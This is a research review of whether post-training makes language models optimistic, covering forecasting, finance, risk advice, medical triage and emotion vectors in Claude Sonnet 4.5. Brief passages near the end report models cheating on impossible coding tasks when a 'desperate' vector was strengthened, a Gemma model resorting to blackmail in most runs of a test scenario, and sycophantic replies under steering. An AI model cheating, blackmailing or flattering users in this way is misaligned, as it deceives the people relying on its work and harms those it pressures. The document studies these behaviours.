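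Questions about real events make it possible to measure errors, but they have a similar trap because most of them ask whether something will happen. A model that leans toward "yes" by y points and toward good news by g points will, on average, overestimate the probability by y + g when "yes" would be good news and by y – g when it would be bad news. If its forecasts are 15 points too high for questions like "Will the ceasefire hold?" and 5 points too high for questions like "Will the bank fail?", then y is 10 and g is 5. A researcher who had only questions about ceasefires would report 15 points of optimism, although 10 of those points come from the lean toward "yes".

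Many studies of forecasting discard the direction of errors because they use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). A forecast of 80% for a merger that fails and one of 20% for a merger that succeeds both score 0.64. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, tested six Claude and Qwen models on 3,000 questions from the betting site Polymarket. On events after the training cutoff, the Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, slightly better than the 0.216 from forecasting the overall frequency of "yes" for every question. These scores don't show whether the models' probabilities were generally too high or too low. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found overconfidence in every model it tested on 300 questions from Kalshi, another prediction market, but its main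 measure, calibration error, also omits the direction of errors.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) measured whether models' forecasts were too high or too low. Spiro gave three models 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that had been settled between 2019 and 2025, and subtracted the outcomes from the forecasts. On average, GPT-4o's probabilities were 11.8 percentage points too high, Claude Sonnet's 7.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro's 14.0. The models may have seen some of the answers in training, since all three were both right and nearly certain on 27% of the questions. As Spiro points out, leaked answers would pull the average error towards zero, so the true overestimate may be larger.

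Smaller models show a bigger gap. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) used 500 questions from July 2024 to August 2025, 15% of which turned out "yes". A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's forecasts averaged 33% without news articles and 49% with them. For Hermes, a Llama-based model of similar size, the averages were 42% and 48%. Lu and Zhang call this an optimism bias, but one of their questions is whether the cryptocurrency company Tether would become insolvent, and a forecast that is too high on that question is pessimistic.

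Hedging towards 50% could also explain these overestimates. A forecaster who answered 50% every time would be 35 points too high on these questions, because "yes" was rare. Qwen with news articles was too high by almost exactly that much. Hedging may explain part of Spiro's result too, if most of the Metaculus questions ended in "no". Questions that usually end in "yes" could help distinguish hedging from a lean towards "yes", because hedging would make the forecasts too low on average, while a lean towards "yes" would still push them upwards.

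#### News that pushes forecasts towards "yes"

News reports mostly cover things that are happening or may happen, so reading them could strengthen a model's lean towards "yes". Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, gave models questions from January to July 2025 with and without news. In one case, a model correctly predicted that the S&P 500 stock index would not be above 6050 on 13 June, but switched to "yes" after reading about record highs. In another, it correctly predicted that tariffs on China would not exceed 150% by the end of June, but switched to "yes" after reading that higher tariffs were likely. Most investors would welcome the first event and dread the second, yet the news moved both forecasts in the same direction. Karkar and Chopra chose these cases to illustrate errors, so they don't indicate how often this happens. In a third example, the news turned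 a correct "yes" into a "no".

Forecasts about war show a similar pattern. *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* (2026) examined prediction markets on whether territory would be captured. Only 3 of 65 such markets ended in "yes". Without news, the models overestimated the probability of capture by an average of 2.0 percentage points, and English-language news raised this to 3.4. The market also overestimated it, by 3.5 points. A capture is good news for one army and bad news for the other, so optimism is a poor description of this bias. The bias accounted for only 2% to 9% of the models' total squared error.

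#### Models that lean towards "no"

Models do not always lean towards "yes". *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) compared models' accuracy on science questions with their accuracy on altered versions. On its scale, a model that always answers "yes" scores +1 and one that always answers "no" scores –1. GPT-4o and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS both scored –0.6, GPT-5.4 scored +0.2, and one other model scored +0.8. GPT-4o therefore leaned strongly towards "no" on this test, although it leaned towards "yes" on Spiro's questions. The subject and form of the question evidently matter as much as the model.

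Tests of logic give similar results. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models strongly favour "yes" and others "no". It also cites Braun (2025), who tested models on almost 38,000 variations of survey-style questions and found that they tended to answer "no" in English, whereas people who fill in surveys tend to answer "yes".

None of this is evidence for or against a positivity bias, because Spiro grouped the Metaculus questions by topic and not by whether "yes" would be welcome. On questions from before ChatGPT appeared, human forecasters on Metaculus made larger errors on much the same topics as the models, with a correlation of 0.87. Spiro takes this to mean that the models inherited human biases from their training text. The correlation is tentative because it covers only five topics, and it was slightly negative for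 later questions. Spiro also suggests that the three models' errors may resemble one another because of similar RLHF training, but did not test this.

### Forecasts about people and stocks

An experiment by Liu and Kirshner (2024), in *The Futures Too Bright*, better separates a bias towards good news from a general lean towards "yes". They found that GPT-4 was too optimistic when it predicted how individual people would fare. The optimism shrank when they recast the task so that the outcome no longer concerned a person but kept the data and conditions identical. A lean towards "yes" should have affected both versions equally.

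Liu and Kirshner trace the bias partly to GPT-4's ability to build a positive narrative from qualitative information. For example, the model might treat a job applicant's two failed businesses as evidence of perseverance, but it would have no similar way to reinterpret two failed tests of a machine part. This explanation would connect optimistic forecasts with the tidy endings in models' fiction, since in both cases the model would be completing a story about someone.

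Liu and Kirshner attribute GPT-4's biases to the human writing it learned from. *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (Chen, Didisheim and colleagues, 2025) cites the same study for an optimism bias associated with post-training alignment. Either account could be right, since people often write kindly about each other and annotators may also have preferred answers that were kind about people. An experiment on GPT-4 alone can't show which of the two produced the tendency.

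#### Stock returns

Stock returns allow a cleaner check because the forecast is a number, so a tendency to answer "yes" can't affect it. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o ten years of a stock's monthly returns and asked it to forecast the next month's. They did this for 500 combinations of stock and month between 1926 and 2023. The stocks had returned an average of 1.38% a month over the ten years and returned 1.12% in the month to be forecast, but GPT-4o's average forecast was 2.0%. Compounded over a year, the forecast comes to about 27% and the actual return to about 14%.

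Part of the excess arose because GPT-4o seemed to treat zero as the minimum expected return. This can't explain all of it, because the middle and upper forecasts were also higher than their historical counterparts.

However, GPT-4o underestimated the chance of large gains. The researchers also asked for a low estimate, which the actual return should fall below 10% of the time, and a high estimate, which it should exceed 10% of the time. The actual return fell below the low estimate 11% of the time, which is about right, but exceeded the high estimate 19% of the time. Markus' Academy's *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases*, a summary of a January 2026 talk by Green, describes the models as optimistic about average returns and pessimistic about the upside. A uniform bias towards good news should have raised the high estimates as well.

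GPT-4o also made higher forecasts from charts of returns than from charts of prices when both showed the same history, which is the reverse of what people do.

Some apparent optimism may come from extending recent trends. In another experiment, GPT-4o used the previous 12 weeks of data to rank ten anonymous stocks by their expected return in the following week, in each of 1,283 contests. It favoured recent winners, although short-term gains tended to reverse. Relabelling the returns as changes in cash flow made little difference, so the tendency isn't specific to share prices. A forecaster who extends trends will look optimistic after a good year and pessimistic after a bad one. However, GPT-4o gave recent gains more weight than recent losses, while the human participants in the original contests did the opposite.

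Optimistic forecasts can influence people who use them. Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) had nearly 300 managers and executives predict the share price of the chip maker Nvidia, then either consult ChatGPT or talk to their peers. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and less accurate, while those who talked to peers became more cautious and more accurate. The accuracy result is weaker evidence than the change in optimism because it depends on how one share moved in one period. If Nvidia had risen sharply, the optimistic forecasts might have been more accurate.

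Chen, Didisheim and colleagues had a post-trained Gemma 2 model label company news as positive or negative. When they turned down a feature associated with positive sentiment, the model labelled fewer items positive, and stock returns were larger after the items it still labelled positive. They interpret this as making the model less optimistic. But a stricter cutoff for good news should pick out stronger news even if the original labels were not too generous.

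### Optimism from missing news

A model can also be too optimistic because its training data lacked the bad news. In *When LLMs Go Abroad*, Cao, Wang and Yi (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and China's DeepSeek R1 forecast share prices and earnings for the end of 2024 for 4,978 companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. Both models' training data ended around the middle of that year.

GPT-4.1's share price forecasts were higher by 2.4 yuan on average, or about 12.5% of the average share price. Its earnings-per-share forecasts were higher by 0.40 yuan, which is 68% of the average actual figure. It also described the companies in more positive language. DeepSeek forecast both price and earnings more accurately.

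A critic of American safety training might see this as an example of its effects. Cao and colleagues considered that explanation and tested it against a simpler one, which is that GPT-4.1 had seen less news about Chinese companies. Several results support the simpler explanation:

- The gap was widest for companies whose bad news had appeared mainly in Chinese media.
- For companies also listed in the United States, which get more coverage in English, the gap was about 30% smaller for prices and 55% smaller for earnings.
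- When the researchers added summaries of two years of Chinese news to the prompt, the gap disappeared. GPT-4.1 became less optimistic, while DeepSeek's answers barely changed.
- The two models made similar forecasts for American companies.

GPT-4.1 was more pessimistic than DeepSeek about prices and earnings for companies whose *good* news had appeared mainly in Chinese media. This is the most telling result, because if GPT-4.1 simply filled gaps in its knowledge with optimistic guesses, it should have been too optimistic about these companies as well.

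Cao and colleagues also invented companies with Chinese-sounding names, so neither model could have had any information about them. If post-training had taught GPT-4.1 to describe Chinese companies more favourably, its forecasts should have been higher for the invented ones too, but they were not.

These tests rule out a difference in post-training as the main cause of the gap between the two models, but both could still share an optimistic bias. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek R1 are both post-trained assistants, and if training had made the forecasts of each 10% too optimistic for every company, comparing them would not reveal it. Detecting that bias would require comparing the average forecast with the average outcome, or each assistant with its base model. Still, the study gives reason to be cautious about attributing a rosy forecast to harmlessness training, because missing news produced a forecast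 that looked just the same.

### Wishful thinking

The most direct way to isolate a bias towards good news is to vary only whether someone wants an event to happen, keeping the event and the evidence the same. Yongsatianchot and Marsella (2025), in *Investigating Motivated Inference in Large Language Models*, did this with scenarios about drawing balls from an urn, a hurricane, American football and quidditch, the fictional sport from *Harry Potter*. A prompt might give the chance of drawing a blue ball as 50%, based on 100 simulations. The outcome was very desirable, very undesirable or somewhere in between for the character the model was playing. A model free of wishful thinking should answer 50% in every case.

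Four models from early 2025 mostly repeated the stated probability. They did so when they had no role to play, and in the urn scenario they did so even when playing a character. Only two showed a clear bias, and only in sport. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, playing a character with a stake in a football game, gave a highly desirable result a 66.5% chance and a highly undesirable one 40%. DeepSeek V3 gave 62.5% and 33% for quidditch.

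In a second experiment, the researchers tried to induce wishful thinking about the urn in a wider range of models, bringing the total across both experiments to ten. They told the models to consider human biases, and in one version they added that the character felt really hopeful. Three models gave clearly higher probabilities to desirable outcomes than to undesirable ones. The effect was largest in Claude 3 Opus, which gave 65.7% for desirable outcomes and 35.5% for undesirable ones. Since the researchers had asked for human-like bias, this looks more like competent role-play than a bias of the model's own.

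All of these models had gone through post-training, and it had not given them a general tendency to expect desirable outcomes. But the test is narrow, because the prompt always supplied the right answer. The models in OptimismBench were also perfectly consistent when a scenario stated the probability, and became inconsistent only when they had to estimate it themselves. GPT-4's optimism about people likewise appeared when it had qualitative details to interpret. If models do have a bias towards good news, it is more likely to appear when they have to make estimates or interpret details than in questions about an urn.

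## Risk assessment and advice

A global positivity bias should make an assistant understate danger, for example by calling a lump probably harmless or a loan probably safe. Harmlessness training could do the reverse, because it rewards warnings, caveats and refusals, and a model that has learned from many of them should overstate danger. Anyone who attributes overly positive outputs to this training has to explain why it would make assistants too favorable about novels but too cautious about headaches.

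Both predictions can be true of the same answer, because a risk judgment has three parts: how likely the harm is, how bad it would be, and what to do about it.

### Likelihood, severity and advice

Suppose a man with chest tightness asks an assistant whether to go to hospital, and 15% of such patients are having a heart attack. Let p be the assistant's estimate of that probability. If he stays at home, the expected cost is p times the cost of a missed heart attack. If he goes, it is (1 – p) times the cost of a needless trip. He should therefore go if

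p > cost of needless trip / (cost of needless trip + cost of missed heart attack)

An assistant that estimates p at 8% is too optimistic. But if it weights a missed heart attack 20 times as heavily as a needless trip, its threshold is 1/21, or about 5%, so it sends him to hospital. Another assistant might correctly estimate p at 15% but weight a missed heart attack only four times as heavily. Its threshold is 20%, so it tells him to wait. Judged only by their advice, the first assistant seems more pessimistic, even though its estimate of the risk is lower.

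Harmlessness training could make advice more cautious without changing the estimates behind it, because annotators can see a warning in an answer but seldom a probability. Severity is harder to study, and few experiments measure it separately. In the nearest evidence, Marks and Vollberg found that most assistants rated small losses as less intense than equal gains, though a base model showed a similar pattern.

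### Fine-tuning on harmless, helpful and honest answers

In *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024) made the kind of comparison that is missing from the research on fiction, reviews and forecasts. They started with a version of Mistral 7B that the company OpenPipe had already optimized. They fine-tuned three copies, each on about 60 examples of one type of answer (harmless, helpful or honest), and a fourth on all three sets. In one harmless example, a user asks how to make a bomb and the assistant declines.

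The researchers then offered each model an imaginary $10, $100 or $500. The model could stake any part of the money on a bet with a 50% chance of doubling the stake and a 50% chance of losing it. The table gives the average stake over 100 answers.

| Fine-tuning data | Stake from $10 | Stake from $100 | Stake from $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.98 | 53.63 | 265.25 |
| Harmless | 5.00 | 49.60 | 247.22 |
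| Helpful | 4.98 | 51.00 | 252.00 |
| Honest | 4.62 | 48.82 | 234.75 |
| All three | 1.82 | 30.57 | 138.38 |

With $10, the harmless and helpful examples lowered the average stake by almost exactly the same amount. With $100 and $500, only the copy trained on all three sets differed significantly from the original, but it had been trained on three times as many examples as the others. Training another copy on 180 helpful examples would show whether the mixture mattered or just the amount of training.

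The effects of the three training sets also overlapped. On new questions about harmlessness, the original model chose the right answer 56% of the time, the copy trained on helpful examples 88%, and the copy trained on honest examples 100%. The experiment therefore separates the three qualities less cleanly than its design suggests.

It is also unclear whether a $5 stake is cautious. The bet is fair, so staking money neither gains nor loses anything on average, which means someone who dislikes risk should stake nothing. The harmless copy staked exactly $5 all 100 times, and GPT-4 staked about half of each sum in the same study. Trained assistants may simply stake half by default.

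A choice between American shares and ten-year government bonds is more realistic, since investors usually expect a higher return for holding shares. Given returns since 2000, the original model put 50% of the money in shares, the harmless copy 49% and the helpful copy 47%. The honest copy and the copy trained on everything each put in about 35%. Harmlessness data made almost no difference here, while honesty data alone had as much effect as all three sets together. When the researchers supplied returns from recessions only, the original put 43% in shares, the harmless copy 22%, the helpful copy 18% and the copy trained on everything 4%.

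Ouyang and colleagues conclude that alignment creates lasting risk aversion, partly because the copy trained on everything staked only $0.99 of its $10 when told to be risk-loving. But it staked more, $1.82, without that instruction, so it may just have followed instructions badly. The harmless copy followed them readily, staking $5.20 when told to be risk-loving and $0.37 when told to be risk-averse.

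Their last test looks more like evidence about optimism. The models read transcripts of companies' calls with investors and predicted changes in capital spending on a scale from –1 (a substantial cut) to 1 (a substantial increase). The average prediction was 0.124 for the original model, 0.050 for the harmless copy, 0.043 for the helpful copy and 0.001 for the copy trained on everything. However, at least half of the last copy's scores were exactly zero, which meant either "no change" or "no information provided". That copy had become noncommittal, which is closer to flattening than to pessimism.

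#### Later comparisons

Full post-training seems to have a smaller effect on risk tolerance. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, gave a 13-question test of financial risk tolerance to the base and chat versions of two models. The chat versions scored slightly lower than the base versions (25.6 vs. 27.8 for Llama 3.1 8B, and 22.7 vs. 26.9 for Qwen2.5 7B). All four scores fall in the average range on the questionnaire's scale.

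Post-training had a larger effect on how the models responded to instructions. The base version of Llama scored 21 when prompted to be cautious and 31 when prompted to be aggressive, while the chat version scored 15 and 42. The gap between the two prompts grew from 10 points to 27, the opposite of what happened to the Mistral copy trained on everything. Wang and colleagues also found that the chat versions' choices between lotteries fitted a single mathematical rule better than the base versions' did. A base model may not have a stable attitude to risk for post-training to change.

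Harmlessness data might instead make models more likely to notice wrongdoing. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, trained Pythia models on Anthropic's mixed helpfulness and harmlessness data, then showed them 983 immoral actions and asked whether each was immoral. The largest model's share of "yes" answers rose from 62% to nearly 80% after imitation training or reinforcement learning, but fell to 46% after DPO. Its agreement with stereotypes about social groups also rose, from 38% before training to 86% after imitation training and 100% after reinforcement learning. A general tendency to answer "yes" could explain both increases, since "yes" was the right answer about the immoral actions but the wrong one about the stereotypes.

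### Medical urgency

Advice about medical urgency is easier to check, because doctors can decide beforehand how soon an invented patient needs care. Under-triage means rating a case as less urgent than the doctors did, and over-triage means rating it as more urgent.

ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, made both errors. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested it on 60 invented cases, each in 16 versions. It under-triaged 52% of emergencies and over-triaged 65% of non-urgent cases. It recognized strokes and severe allergic reactions, but for diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, it recommended an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours. AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, a summary for family doctors, notes that ChatGPT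 Health did well on cases of intermediate urgency.

Random error might explain this pattern, because emergencies are at the top of the scale and can only be mistakenly rated too low, while non-urgent cases are at the bottom and can only be mistakenly rated too high. A general tendency to understate or overstate danger does not explain it. The figure for emergencies is also based on only 64 responses, from four cases in 16 versions each.

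Warnings did not always match the danger. Crisis messages appeared more often when suicidal users described no specific method than when they described one. In borderline cases, the advice was also much more likely to change when family or friends made light of the symptoms, usually towards less urgent care.

#### Separating the estimate from the advice

In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) asked each model about the same cases in separate conversations, once for the probability that the patient needed emergency care and once for a recommendation. They could then work out the probability at which the model began recommending hospital, and from that how heavily it weighted a missed emergency.

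If one patient needs emergency care and another doesn't, the four models in the main comparison would rate the first as more likely to need it 95% to 99% of the time. One of them was GPT-5-mini, reportedly the model behind ChatGPT Health. Yet ChatGPT Health had caught only 48% of the emergencies, while sending about 10% of the other patients to an emergency department. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as serious as a needless referral, it caught roughly 50% more emergencies without making more needless referrals.

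Yamin and colleagues conclude that much of the under-triage came from the weighting rather than from poor medical knowledge. The weighting can't explain all of it, because ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than decisions based on GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have caught at the same rate of false alarms. Yamin's team also couldn't retest the product, because the version Ramaswamy and colleagues tested is no longer available and OpenAI has not published the product's instructions.

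Without instructions about priorities, the 18 model configurations tested weighted missed emergencies more heavily than needless referrals, though by very different amounts. These weights resemble the caution that harmlessness training should produce, but they are hard to interpret because the models' probability estimates were mostly inaccurate. An optimistic estimate can make ordinary advice look very cautious. For example, if a model gives a 10% probability to patients whose real risk is 30%, and sends everyone at 10% or above to hospital, its estimates imply that it treats a missed emergency as nine times as bad as a needless trip, while the real risk implies a ratio of only about 2.3.

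#### Asking a model to be safe

Patients rarely describe everything at once, so Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026) made the right response in *CARE-Bench* depend on what the patient had disclosed so far. The model might need to ask a question or recommend self-care, a non-urgent appointment or urgent care. The researchers tested 11 models on 269 such situations, with and without a short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented. The table gives error rates (%) for five of the models without and with the instruction.

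| Model | Urgent cases missed | Needless urgent advice | Any needed care missed | Any needless care advised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15.7 → 9.8 | 18.3 → 16.5 | 23.3 → 5.5 | 43.1 → 56.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.6 → 13.7 | 10.1 → 8.3 | 28.8 → 4.8 | 34.1 → 48.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.7 → 23.5 | 14.2 → 8.3 | 6.2 → 17.8 | 61.8 → 35.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 37.3 → 25.5 | 5.5 → 7.8 | 23.3 → 9.6 | 44.7 → 68.3 |
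| Gemini Pro | 45.1 → 37.3 | 2.8 → 6.0 | 78.8 → 63.7 | 6.5 → 14.6 |

The models differed widely. Even with the instruction, Gemini Pro failed to recommend professional care in nearly two-thirds of the cases that needed it, while GPT-5.5 recommended it in more than half of the cases that did not. A bias common to all post-trained models would not produce these opposite errors.

Asking the 11 models for safety moved many of their answers towards the middle option, a non-urgent appointment. Nine recommended needless care more often, but eight gave needless urgent advice less often, and five missed urgent cases more often.

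Some of the apparent over-caution comes from giving advice before asking a needed question, which doesn't necessarily mean the model overestimated the danger. In 74 of the 123 situations where professional care counted as unnecessary, the right response was to ask a question. With the safety instruction, the models did so only about a third of the time, and their most common mistake was to recommend an appointment instead.

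Current chatbots made fewer mistakes in more specialized tests. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026) examined 150 answers from each of three models to questions about respiratory problems.

| Model | Under-triage, all cases | Over-triage, all cases | Under-triage, high-risk cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 4.7% | 5.3% | 8% |
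| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9.3% | 6.7% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 | 13.3% | 7.3% | 22% |

The models differed significantly in under-triage but not in over-triage, so differences in caution alone do not explain why some did worse. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* (2025), a much smaller comparison with the British health service's symptom checker, found that ChatGPT and Gemini recognized all five emergencies but showed some caution, over-triaging a kidney infection.

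These medical tests used finished assistants, so they can't show which part of post-training produced the errors.

### Recommendations and salience in OptimismBench

A pilot by Cho and Koshiyama appears to show models being cautious in their advice but optimistic about what matters. They gave seven models ten scenarios, ten times each, including one in which a council is considering a proposal for bike lanes. The recommendation score compared how strongly a model would recommend approving the proposal with how strongly it would recommend postponing it for further study, each rated from 0 to 100. Six models scored between –13 and –69, which Cho and Koshiyama interpret as caution, and Mistral Large scored +5.5.

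The salience score is meant to compare the importance of opportunities and risks. All seven models scored between +16 and +42, which Cho and Koshiyama take to mean that models give more weight to opportunities than to equally framed risks.

Neither conclusion follows, because both scores, like the benchmark's probability score, are the sum of two ratings minus 100. A recommendation score of –69 means the two ratings add up to 31. A model could get it by rating approval of the bike lanes 31 and postponement 0, or the reverse. A very cautious model that rated approval 0 and postponement 100 would score zero. Low totals may be sensible, since the council could also approve an amended proposal.

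Likewise, a salience score of +42 means that the ratings for opportunities and risks add up to 142. Both could be 71, in which case the model rated both as important. Risks could also be at 90 and opportunities at 52, which would be pessimistic.

Cho and Koshiyama also do not make clear how they obtained the salience ratings. They describe two ratings from 0 to 100, but in their published prompt they ask for the three most important factors in a scenario and whether each is positive, negative or neutral. Counting the positive and negative factors in those answers would test optimism more directly.

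## What post-training changes inside the model

Post-training shifts a model's outputs in different directions depending on the task, so a global shift is hard to confirm or rule out. Researchers can also look for one in the model's activations, the numbers it computes for each token at each layer. Some patterns in these numbers track emotion regardless of the text's subject. If post-training made a model more positive everywhere, the patterns for happy emotions should be stronger afterwards, even before the model starts writing. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, most of these patterns became weaker after post-training.

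### Finding and reading an emotion vector

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) listed 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless", in the Anthropic study *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. For each emotion, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 12 stories on each of 100 topics, about 205,000 in all. They told the model not to name the emotion or use a close synonym, so it had to convey the emotion through behaviour, dialogue and circumstances.

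The researchers then ran the stories back through the model and averaged its activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. An emotion's vector is

v = average activation for that emotion – average activation for all the emotions

The subtraction removes whatever the stories have in common. The researchers also removed the main directions in which activations varied across emotionally neutral dialogues, since those probably reflect something other than emotion.

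To measure an emotion's strength in new text, they calculated the cosine between its vector and the activation h at a given token:

reading = (v · h) / (|v| × |h|)

The result is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and –1 if they are opposite. Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and the average was (6, 2) for joyful stories and (4, 2) for all stories. The joy vector would be the difference, (2, 0), and a new activation of (3, 4) would have a reading of 0.6. Real activations have thousands of numbers, most of which have nothing to do with joy, so readings are much smaller. In the comparison below, no average exceeds 0.05.

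The readings respond to meaning as well as emotional words. When a user reported taking a larger, more dangerous dose of Tylenol, the reading for "afraid" rose, although only the number in the message had changed. The vectors differ most in valence. The direction along which they vary most accounts for 26% of their variance, and an emotion's position along it correlates at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotion is.

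### Claude Sonnet 4.5 before and after post-training

Sofroniew and colleagues applied the same vectors to the base version of Sonnet 4.5 and to the finished assistant. They took the readings at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply. In a separate test with eight prompts, readings at this token had a correlation of 0.87 with the emotional content of the reply. The table gives average readings over all the prompts for some of the 171 emotions.

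| Emotion | Base model | After post-training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brooding | –0.014 | 0.027 | +0.040 |
| Gloomy | 0.002 | 0.033 | +0.031 |
| Reflective | –0.004 | 0.026 | +0.030 |
| Sad | –0.002 | 0.025 | +0.026 |
| Serene | 0.019 | 0.041 | +0.022 |
| Thankful | 0.020 | 0.039 | +0.019 |
| Anxious | –0.012 | 0.003 | +0.014 |
| Happy | 0.011 | –0.006 | –0.018 |
| Enthusiastic | 0.006 | –0.021 | –0.027 |
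| Exuberant | 0.009 | –0.019 | –0.028 |
| Playful | –0.002 | –0.030 | –0.028 |
| Spiteful | –0.006 | –0.036 | –0.030 |

The researchers describe this as a shift towards lower valence (pleasantness) and lower arousal (emotional intensity). The largest changes support this description. Nine of the ten emotions that rose most are unpleasant, with "reflective" the exception, and six of the ten that fell most are pleasant. But neither valence nor arousal alone describes the change, since serenity and gratitude also rose, spite and smugness fell, and anxiety and stress rose despite being high in arousal. The finished assistant's highest readings were for "empathetic", "sympathetic" and "serene", which suggests a subdued and caring character more than a miserable one.

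The model's replies changed in a similar way. When a user called the model "basically perfect", the base version replied that it was flattered but not perfect, while the finished version replied that such praise made it "a bit uncomfortable".

#### How broad the shift is

The prompts included neutral questions and emotionally challenging messages, such as one from a lonely user who says only the AI understands them. For each emotion, the researchers compared the change on the neutral prompts with the change on the challenging ones. The two sets of changes had a correlation of 0.90, and the researchers concluded that post-training had altered the model consistently across contexts.

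This comparison gives more direct evidence of a broad shift than any single output test can, because both versions share their pretraining and nearly the same pattern of changes appeared on prompts with very different emotional content. The shift is away from cheerfulness, which fits poorly with the popular complaint about positivity bias.

The correlation is less decisive than it looks, though. Many of the 171 vectors are near-duplicates, so they don't provide 171 independent comparisons. All the readings also come from the same position in the conversation. If post-training added one fixed pattern to the activation at that position, whatever the user asked, each emotion's reading would change by about the same amount on every prompt, and the correlation would be close to 1. Such a pattern might mark the start of an assistant's reply and disappear a few sentences into a short story.

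Another experiment in the same paper partly answers this objection. Sofroniew and colleagues asked each version how it would feel about 64 activities and took readings on the words describing the activity instead of at the colon. In their published figures, the reading for "blissful" was lower after post-training for nearly all the activities, usually by less than 0.01. It fell from 0.029 to 0.024 for helping with poetry and stories, and from 0.018 to 0.012 for converting units. The shift therefore appears at more than one position, although these prompts are also about the assistant's own feelings.

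None of the prompts tested whether the shift carries over into fiction or forecasts. It may not, because the vectors represent whichever emotion is most relevant to the next few words. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), they track a character's emotions while Claude writes a story and may return to the assistant's afterward. Post-training could therefore make the assistant gloomier without making its stories gloomier.

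Emotion vectors can also affect behaviour without changing the tone of the text. Strengthening the "desperate" vector during impossible programming tasks made the model cheat much more often, sometimes without any visible sign of desperation in its reasoning.

#### What harmlessness training contributed

The comparison covers all of Sonnet 4.5's post-training, so it can't isolate the effect of the harmlessness data. The researchers suggest that training pushed the assistant away from both "sycophantic enthusiasm and defensive hostility". Either shift could result from training for honesty or for a particular character.

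The base model also shows some assistant behaviour. When asked about being withdrawn from service, it described itself as an assistant that Anthropic had created to be "helpful, harmless, and honest". It must have learned this description from its training text, so the baseline may already have included some of what post-training usually teaches.

Harmlessness training more likely shows up in the models' preferences. Sofroniew and colleagues had each version choose between pairs of the 64 activities, then ranked the activities by the results. The two rankings were similar except for unsafe and misaligned activities, which the post-trained model ranked much lower. Being "free from human oversight and monitoring" dropped from the upper half of the ranking to near the bottom. The reading for "hostile" on those words was 0.012 before post-training and 0.011 after, so the training seems to have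 changed what the model chose without making its reading of the option much more hostile.

Harmlessness training might lower valence. In transcripts from Sonnet 4.5's reinforcement learning, the "angry" vector was active when the model refused harmful requests. Rewarding many such refusals could strengthen negative emotions in the assistant's replies, though the average reading for "angry" barely changed.

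### Steering and the trade-off between sycophancy and harshness

Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether emotion vectors affect the model's replies by adding them to its activations or subtracting them as it wrote, a technique called steering. The users in these tests made very unlikely claims, and the researchers scored the replies for sycophancy and needless harshness.

Adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vector made the replies more sycophantic. Subtracting any of them reduced sycophancy but made the replies harsher. Adding "desperate", "angry" or "afraid" also increased harshness, with mixed effects on sycophancy.

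In one example, a user believed that their paintings predicted the future and was scared to paint disasters. Without steering, the model politely explained how people remember coincidences and forget misses. Adding "loving" made it reply that "you might be painting with extraordinary intuition", while subtracting "loving" made it reject the idea more bluntly than the unsteered reply did. Subtracting "calm" produced an abusive reply that said the user was having a breakdown and needed a psychiatrist immediately.

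A single change to this model's activations affects both warmth and agreement, so the two share an internal cause. This could explain why training a model to be warm can also make it sycophantic, even if nobody rewards agreement. It also means that positivity bias and sycophancy could have the same source.

The experiment doesn't show which of the two faults the vectors produce. The "loving" vector could make the model kinder in general, more likely to agree with the user, or both. Steering the model while a user disparages their own good work would help distinguish these effects.

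The experiment also does not show that post-training made Sonnet 4.5 more or less sycophantic through these vectors. In the painting example, the researchers added or subtracted a vector at a tenth of the typical activation strength, which changes that vector's reading by roughly 0.1. Post-training changed the average readings much less, and in different directions: –0.018 for "happy", +0.006 for "loving" and +0.004 for "calm".

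### Emotion vectors in open models

Other researchers have found similar emotion vectors in open-weight models. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) reports that the main direction of variation correlated with human ratings of valence in both Apertus-8B (up to 0.76) and Gemma-4-E4B (up to 0.83). *Gemotions*, an informal replication on a 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model, also found that valence was the main difference between the vectors at every layer it examined. Its steering effects were small. In a scenario that the Anthropic team had also used, the model resorted to blackmail 82% of the time with the "calm" vector added and 91% with it subtracted.

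Neither project compared a model with its base version. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) showed that the base version of Gemma 2 27B already had the arrangement of emotions, so post-training can't have produced it.

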